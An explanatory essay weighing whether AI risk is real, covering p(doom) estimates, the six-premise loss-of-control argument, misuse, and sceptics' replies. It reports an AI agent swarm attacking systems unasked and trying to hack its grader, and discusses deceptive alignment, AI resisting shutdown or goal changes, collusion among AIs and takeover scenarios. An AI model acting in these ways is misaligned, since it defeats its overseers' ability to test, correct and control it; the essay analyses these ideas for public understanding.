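# Is AI risk real? How people reach a view, and when they can reasonably withhold one

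## What people mean when they ask whether AI risk is real

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) does serious harm. In public debate the phrase often means something narrower, the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humans. The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and far surpass human intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

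The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which, like his previous employer OpenAI, builds some of the most capable AI systems. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts and a third by Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems. Marks wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

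Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the panic that followed, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. Many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder, or for fear marketing ahead of a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The warning itself was old, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out; the size of the reaction was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX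 both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

### The basic terms

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both nouns need explaining.

Superintelligence is an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hubinger had such future systems in mind. He rated the risk from existing models as "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted. He and Coxon think the danger may come soon because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Coxon said he left because of this and expected it to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In *We Must Pace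 the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the process was already starting across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Brookings gives a small example of failure. Developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, assuming that this would teach it to win, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points. Developers can switch off a program like this and try again. The worry about superintelligence is that a system with the wrong aim might be more capable than the people trying to correct it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

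A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Hubinger's credence that AI will kill all humans by about 2036 is above 0.1, which is compatible with thinking that it probably will not. AI researchers call such a credence a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Coxon called the word "doom" "kind of silly" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A p(doom) is a statement of opinion, unlike the crash rate of an airliner, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likens giving one to making up a number.

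### Five claims

"Everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real," concluded The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A person who says that AI risk is real may be making any of at least five claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. AI already does harm.
2. AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. The probability of a catastrophe is too high to ignore.
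4. A catastrophe is likely unless something changes.
5. A catastrophe is nearly certain.

If the question is about present harm, there are incidents to point to. Amodei describes one from 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, but the incident alone does not establish this.

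Saying that AI *could* cause a catastrophe tells a reader very little, because a one-in-a-million event could happen too. Coxon's and Hubinger's most quoted sentences both use "could", and a reader can tell how worried Hubinger was only because he also gave a figure. The claim is also about systems that do not exist yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

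"Too high to ignore" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deliberately uses a low estimate. It asks the reader to grant that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. The chance of disaster within those five years is smaller than the chance of arrival, so the argument depends on how much is at stake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) illustrates the stakes by noting that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves over eight million lives in expectation. The 2023 statement on extinction also treats the risk as too high to ignore. It calls for priority but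 gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

The claim that catastrophe is likely unless something changes is conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who later joined its board, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. How worrying that is depends on how likely we are to build it that way. Suppose two people both put the chance of losing control at 80% in that case. One thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody will build superintelligence that way, which makes the risk 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The other thinks there is a 5% chance, which makes it 4%. They agree about the technology but disagree about what companies and governments will do. Amodei makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He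 thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is at the far end, having put the chance of doom at 99.99%. *The Problem*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is similarly stark, arguing that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". This claim is also conditional, so a person could accept it and still think catastrophe unlikely, because they expect the technology to take longer or governments to stop it.

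### Which catastrophe, and how it comes about

The later claims in the list all contain the word "catastrophe", which speakers use for at least three different outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose control over their future, for instance because AI systems run the world and nobody can take the power back. The third is large-scale loss of life, such as a pandemic that kills a billion people but leaves survivors who could rebuild.

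Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes very many deaths or a lasting breakdown of society, even if humanity would recover. People use these terms loosely, however. Gowers uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI. Semafor's headline described "top AI pioneers" reaffirming a warning of human extinction, but Christiano, one of the two people quoted, spoke of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that most people could die. That describes disempowerment, possibly with mass death, which is different from the prospect Hubinger described.

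The causes differ as well. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI, such as designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. In a loss of control, the AI system itself acts against people's interests and they cannot stop it. The two risks need different remedies. Aligning a system to do what its user wants does not prevent misuse, because the user may be a terrorist. Amodei writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A person may reasonably worry much more about one than the other, and a single p(doom) does not show which.

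### The public estimates

Axios has collected many of the best-known estimates. It gives Hinton's without a deadline, but *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) includes one. The estimates range from that of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, to Yampolskiy's.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", undefined | no deadline |
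| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | within three decades |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom", undefined | no deadline |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome; things go "really, really badly" | no deadline |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | no deadline |

Hubinger, Hinton, Musk and Amodei agree less than they appear to, because only Hubinger and Hinton name the same outcome, and their estimates cover different periods. If the risk were constant from year to year, Hubinger's 10% over one decade would grow to 27% over three (1 − 0.9³). Hinton's 10–20% over three decades would be roughly 3.5–7% per decade, which is below Hubinger's figure. Constant risk is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows how much it can matter when an estimate leaves out its time period.

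Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover extinction, a worldwide dictatorship or an economic collapse. In his September essay, he warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expects the damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails. His 25% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of different things, so they don't show that Amodei is the more pessimistic of the two.

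Deadlines also change when people repeat a forecast. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which is about four years away, and Hubinger of "the next decade", which is ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

### Disagreements that are partly about the question

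Conversely, people who sound opposed sometimes agree on a good deal. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, calls superintelligence a fairy tale because, he says, nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible. He rejects the forecast of extinction but accepts that AI does damage, and he thinks the AI companies' obsession with superintelligence can do real harm. He disagrees with Hubinger about whether superintelligence is within reach, and he can do so without claiming that such a system would be safe.

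The Brookings commentary from July 2025 says that building superintelligence before there is progress on alignment "seems to be extremely risky", which is close to what Christiano says. It reads at first like a flat dismissal because it describes superintelligence as remote and advises policymakers to give most of their time to more urgent problems. The disagreement is over timing, and later developments have weakened the commentary's view of timing. That view rested partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but by September 2026 Amodei was naming AI's part in building its successors as the main cause of faster progress.

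In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) agrees with all of Amodei's observations and most of his concerns, but still felt strongly opposed to the essay. He worries primarily about "what it does to us", meaning what AI does to everyone outside the companies that build it. A scale from survival to extinction doesn't capture that worry, and a yes-or-no question doesn't separate these positions any better. Snoswell and colleagues reported five experts' answers to the question of whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no, but an expert could give that answer because they think the danger is impossible, distant, or less severe than extinction.

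Clearer wording would remove only some of the disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy would be far apart even if they were discussing the same outcome and the same date. It would also be unclear what the arguments and evidence support, why informed people who know the same arguments reach such different conclusions, and whether someone who has looked into the matter can reasonably remain undecided. Gowers, for example, wrote that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not really know how worried he ought to be.

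## The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe is about loss of control. It has six premises:

1. People will build AI systems that greatly exceed human ability.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Their goals may differ from ours in ways that developers fail to detect.
4. Most goals give a system a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
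5. A capable enough system could succeed in gaining power.
6. The result would be catastrophic.

Writers who start from roughly these premises draw conclusions of very different strength. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the debate, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask readers to treat the argument as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the much stronger claim in its title, where "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace wrote the argument out to look for holes in it. She found many, but still thought the risk "a reasonable concern".

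### Premise 1: AI will greatly exceed human ability

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential argument for this premise, which Bales and colleagues set out step by step. Chalmers argued that people will build human-level AI, since evolution produced human-level intelligence and nothing in principle stops humans from doing the same artificially. If they can develop their method further, AI that surpasses most humans will soon follow. That AI will then help build systems far above the human level. The last step depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

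MIRI adds reasons to doubt that AI progress would stall near the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human player three days later.

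The proportionality thesis is the weak point. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, then after 25 generations the newest system is more than ten times as capable as the first. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers himself considered diminishing returns. Bales and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that we may be able to rank systems by intelligence without being able to say that one is 10% more intelligent than another, in which case the thesis has no clear meaning.

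They also offer a partial defence. The thesis need only hold for long enough to produce AI far above the human level, and progress could be slow and indirect, through years of trial and error by human engineers. They think neither side has made a fully convincing case. Since they wrote, AI has taken a large part in building its successors, as Amodei's account of 2026 shows, which makes an early levelling-off less plausible. How fast the process will go is still unsettled. Grace points out that technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries, and that a feedback loop can be slow.

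The argument may not need superintelligence. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. The later premises depend on ability at tasks useful for gaining power, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research, and a system could be very good at these while being mediocre at much else.

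### Premise 2: These systems will pursue goals

The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps steering towards a win, changing its plans when its opponent gets in the way. A "goal" in this sense doesn't imply feelings or consciousness.

MIRI argues that to complete long tasks in an unpredictable world, such as running an engineering project for months, an AI has to notice obstacles, find ways round them and keep pursuing its goal. Customers will pay for an AI that can do this, so developers will try to build one, and training may produce these abilities even if developers do not aim for them.

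Coherence arguments offer a more theoretical reason to expect advanced AI to have goals. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. A trader could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it had its original fruit and less money. According to the argument, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning that it scores every outcome on a single scale and picks the action with the highest average score. The argument concludes that advanced systems would have goals because they would not be exploitable. Some philosophers, including Bales, have disputed the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility.

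Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers everything from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She can imagine a system made of a huge number of learned reflexes that tidies a house reliably without ever searching for strange new ways to do it. Economic pressure may favour something in the middle, because a system that will do anything for its goal is also a nuisance to its owner, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

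Part of this argument is out of date. In 2022 Grace imagined a future in which most customers wanted tools like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. Companies now sell agents, and the swarm that Amodei described attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Grace's distinction still matters because an agent can work for days on a piece of software without seeking control over anything else. The existence of agents therefore does not show that AI systems will be goal-directed in the strong sense that makes the later premises alarming.

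### Premise 3: Their goals may differ from ours, undetected

Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They run it on tasks, score the results and let an algorithm adjust billions of internal numbers so that the system scores better. Nobody can tell what goals the system has by reading those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" in their book (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

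Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. One is reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing, as they did with the racing program that went round in circles collecting points. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. Researchers trained one system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. MIRI compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced humans who like sugar and fat, a taste that once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to buy junk food.

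One objection is that a very intelligent system might recognize that a bad goal was bad. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to an end. But they argue that to threaten humanity, an AI would need a broader kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their goals in this way.

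Grace argues that alignment does not have to be perfect. People's values differ too, and most of us do not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. The danger depends on how far an AI's values would be from ours. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's values left out our dislike of boredom, for example, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values as well as existing systems have learned faces might serve us quite well.

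The comparison with generated faces has a problem, because anyone can check a face by looking at it, while developers judge a system's values by its behaviour. A system that understood its situation could behave well while it was being tested, and Grace concedes that its real values could then be almost anything. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and the premise depends heavily on how often training produces it. The comparison with evolution cannot settle that because, as Kraus notes, evolution had no engineer who could stop it, run clever tests and make changes.

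The argument also assumes that people would build and deploy such systems despite the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that a catastrophe is bad for business and that humans decide what they build. Bales and colleagues reply that competition between companies and between governments encourages haste, that some people will not take the danger seriously, and that good intentions do not help much if nobody can see the problem before deployment. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom.

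### Premise 4: Most goals give a reason to gain power

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide variety of final goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, an AI system whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. It could not prove anything while switched off, so it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown even without an instinct for self-preservation. It would also have a reason to stop its developers from giving it a new goal, because with a new goal it would prove fewer theorems.

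Sceptics have challenged parts of the list. Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, because an improved successor might not share their goals, the same problem human developers face. Dmitri Gallow finds only some of the subgoals plausibly convergent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that it hardly matters what most possible goals have in common, because developers will not pick a goal at random. We need to know whether power would serve the goals that training produces.

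Even when power would help achieve a goal, the effort and risk of seeking it may outweigh the benefit. Grace would like some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she never considers it. An AI system could have more reason to try. As a rough calculation, suppose it would achieve all of its goal if it took power and none of it if it tried and failed. If it could achieve 90% of the goal by cooperating with people, trying to take power would make sense only if its chance of success were above 90%. If cooperation would achieve only 1%, a 2% chance would be enough. The premise is therefore most worrying for goals with no natural limit, pursued over a long period by a system that is already strong. A system that cares only about winning its current timed chess game has no reason to accumulate resources.

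*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the objection that humans have goals too, yet mostly do not try to enslave each other. Humans are divided and usually care at least a little about other people. A single, unified agent with enough power and no concern for anyone's welfare might well try to take control.

Even then it might prefer a deal, since war harms both sides. Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can expect 60 from a war and the humans 20, so any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both. Goldstein applies this bargaining model of war to AI with broadly human capabilities in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail between humans and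 such an AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 90% and the humans put them at 50%, the AI will hold out for at least 80 and the humans will offer at most 60. Goldstein also expects commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it.

### Premise 5: A capable enough system could succeed

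MIRI compares a superintelligence to, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI argues that humanity would lose to them for the same reason an 11th-century army would lose to a modern one. Bales and colleagues describe two less dramatic ways AI systems might gain power. They might gain it by sheer numbers, because software is easy to copy, or people might hand it over voluntarily, for example by giving AI systems control of military drones.

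Grace objects that power comes largely from living in a society that has stored up knowledge and learned to coordinate, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in a rich country today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. On this view, an AI system somewhat cleverer than the best human would be up against the whole of society, and could be at a severe disadvantage if people owned it, paid it nothing and gave it no rights.

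This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could quickly take over, but it is less reassuring about millions of copies that share what they learn. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

MIRI concedes, however, that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than we do could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, though it expects clever planning to make up for much of this. Kraus adds that defenders can make each step harder. Companies can guard their models against theft, laboratories can tighten security, and cheap AI monitors can read everything a more powerful system writes. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, with their own reasons to oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply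 that those agents might collude and leave humans out. Whether they would depends on how well developers had aligned them, so the argument returns to premise 3.

### Premise 6: The result would be catastrophic

If an AI system took power permanently, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if humans survived. The claim that humans would go extinct needs its own support.

MIRI gives three reasons to expect a catastrophe from advanced AI. People depend on air, food, water and sunlight, and a system with other aims could find other uses for all of them. People are also potential rivals, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. And machines that copied themselves exponentially could produce so much waste and heat that the Earth became uninhabitable within months. Some optimists cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a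 superior producer gains from trading with an inferior one. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses after the car was invented.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is not convinced by the argument. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responded to Coxon's television appearance two days after Coxon's resignation. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon, and he thinks superintelligence is still some way off. Even if machines had both the motive and the superintelligence, and we could not unplug them, he argues, you would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He has never seen anyone do this "with nuance and sophistication", and he finds even the best attempt, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, weak on this point. He made a similar objection in 2023,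 when he was relatively unworried about extinction because "the scenarios are not that concrete", according to *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023). He does not think AI is safe, however, and *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that AI will lead to deaths.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible case of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five classes according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. It illustrates each class with a story of how this could happen, but does not forecast that any of the stories will come true.

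| Who intends to kill | What happens | How many die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and politics, machine infrastructure replaces farmland, and people starve | Most of those who remain |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger attack until the war is global | Almost all |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff | Most |
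| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Most or all |
| AI systems | Two AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material | All |

Marcus asks how *every* human dies, and only the last story, the one about AI, clearly ends with everyone dead. The story about individuals comes close, but its plotters practise until they have solved all the problems, so it leaves out the method he wants explained. In the AI story, the war kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasant lives under AI rule, then die when the systems in charge no longer need them.

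This answers part of Marcus's objection. A system that controlled the land, the food supply and the robots would not have to win a war that kills eight billion people, because it could kill them slowly or let them die through neglect. But the story assumes most of what premise 5 is supposed to show. In it, an AI system bribes an employee with a bag of cash, obtains a copy of a more powerful system and soon announces that the two systems control the internet and many of the world's robots. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, agrees with Marcus that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. Critch is an AI researcher and Tsimerman a mathematician, and their stories contain hardly any epidemiology or military analysis.

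The stories also give little support to predictions of extinction by 2030, the date in Marcus's title. In the story where people starve, robots join the workforce as legal persons only in 2030, and the famine comes after that. Marcus therefore has a strong case against anyone confident of extinction this decade, but a weaker one against the claim that AI could permanently take control, because people can defend that claim without explaining how everyone would die.

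### From "could" to "almost certainly will"

The six premises support "could". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also worked from the threat of power-seeking AI, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. To get from his sort of figure to Yudkowsky's, you need stronger premises:

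- Superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI, so there will be little time to learn from the systems in between.
- Current methods give developers almost no control over a superintelligence's goals, and almost all the goals it could end up with are lethal.
- Alignment has to work on the first critical try, because methods that work on weaker systems cannot be relied on for one that is able to take over.
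- A misaligned superintelligence would win, whatever defences people had prepared.

The 90% figure also assumes that governments do not step in. The book's thesis avoids that assumption by starting with "if".

Much depends on the third of these. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building a spacecraft, which engineers can test only on Earth and cannot repair near Mars. An AI system too weak to take over is in a different situation from one that could, so passing every test in the first situation proves little about the second. Kraus accepts that this might be so, but asks why there should be such a sharp divide between the two situations. If ability rises gradually, developers could use each generation to help align the next, and mistakes would show up while they were still survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust.

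The first added premise has a similar problem. In a discussion below MIRI's text, someone suggested a more modest wording, in which humans can no longer compete at a task within a few years of AI becoming competitive at it. Another participant replied that this "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". A few years is a long time in AI development, and people could learn a lot in that time from systems about as capable as themselves.

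Kraus also doubts that society would develop superintelligence without noticing the danger. In the book's story, a system called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as it finishes training. Its developers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. In reality, a proof of the hypothesis found with AI came in November 2026, two months after warnings of extinction had reached a mass audience. The story leaves out this existing alarm, though alarm does not guarantee a good response.

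An argument with many premises can support near-certainty only if each premise is very likely. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 26% chance. For the conclusion to reach 90%, each premise would need a little over 98%. But people who expect disaster do not usually reason this way. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, written in reply to Chalmers's request for explicit premises, their view is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". That fairly describes how people form beliefs, but a view formed this way is harder to check. In *More Was Possible*, the critic Clara Collier complains that the book does not fully explain its premises. *Book Review* is sympathetic and accepts nearly everything else, but would insert "probably" before "dies".

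Grace tests the whole argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from ours, they seek power and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the human race. The obvious reply is that corporations are made of people and cannot think at ten thousand times human speed. The argument then depends on these differences, and anyone making it has to show that AI systems will have them to a dangerous degree. Grace did not see how anyone could come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely. You can share that doubt and reject all four added premises, and still accept all six original ones.

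### The misuse argument

Bales and colleagues set misuse aside, but the argument for it is shorter:

1. AI will make it much easier to cause harm on an enormous scale, for example with engineered pathogens or automated weapons.
2. Some person, company or state will want to use it that way.
3. Safeguards and defences will at some point fail to stop them.
4. The result would be catastrophic.

This argument does not depend on premises 2, 3 or 4 of the loss-of-control argument. The AI may have no goals of its own, or share its user's goals perfectly, and never seek power. It does not need to be able to overpower humanity, because people supply the intent and some of the means. It also does not need to be superintelligent, since a system that was very good at biology and poor at everything else might be enough.

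Critch and Tsimerman's stories about states, institutions and individuals all belong here. In the first two, nobody sets out to kill everyone. The states want to defend their borders, and the robotics company wants a bargaining chip. The objection that hardly anybody wants to destroy humanity therefore applies only to the story about individuals. Marcus gave an example of the same kind in 2023, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In his example, people use AI to manipulate markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war.

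The third premise is the most open to doubt, because defenders will also have AI, and every laboratory that tightens its security removes an opportunity for attack. But attackers need only one defence to fail, and each person willing to try adds another attempt. The step from catastrophe to extinction is again the hardest to justify. Marcus thought his nuclear scenario "pretty serious", but said "I don't know" when it came to extinction.

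## The arguments that the danger is small or manageable

Some sceptics give reasons to expect that the danger from AI is small or that people will keep it under control. Their main reasons are that intelligence has limits, that it does not bring a desire for power, that society adopts new technology slowly, and that people will have many chances to intervene. These arguments go further than criticism of the case for catastrophe, because a flaw in that case would not show that AI is safe.

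Pinker defended this side in a public exchange in autumn 2026. On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to join what he called "a spectator sport", but stood by his claim that most such scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker returned to the subject at length in November. As Robbins (2026) points out in a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but they disagree about what kind of machine it is.

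### Intelligence may not be a single quantity

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and ends in a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". His alternative runs roughly as follows:

1. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.
2. What it can do is also limited by what it knows about the world.
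3. It can get that knowledge only through observation and experiment.
4. So nobody can create an all-powerful mind just by adding more intelligence.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, supports the first step by arguing that, whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts. He does not offer his own definition of intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, which left open what the tests were measuring. When the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected experts' definitions, they found about seventy, no two of which quite agreed.

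Alexander replies that he needs only a common-sense comparison of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus noticed that early GPT models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected later versions to get this right and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 got it right. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved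 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander also cites evidence about general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees one in AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

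AI models' skills have tended to improve together, but this is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it seems. Each generation of models has had more data and computing power than the last, which could raise many separate skills at once, just as wealth gives a country both better hospitals and better roads. For the question of risk, though, it hardly matters why the skills rise together, because a system that was better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion would be dangerous even if these abilities were unrelated.

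The danger also doesn't depend on omniscience. A system could outperform the best humans at nearly everything and still be ignorant of many things. The first step of Pinker's argument is therefore a good objection to careless talk about unlimited intelligence, but it doesn't give us much reason to think that AI will remain less capable than humans.

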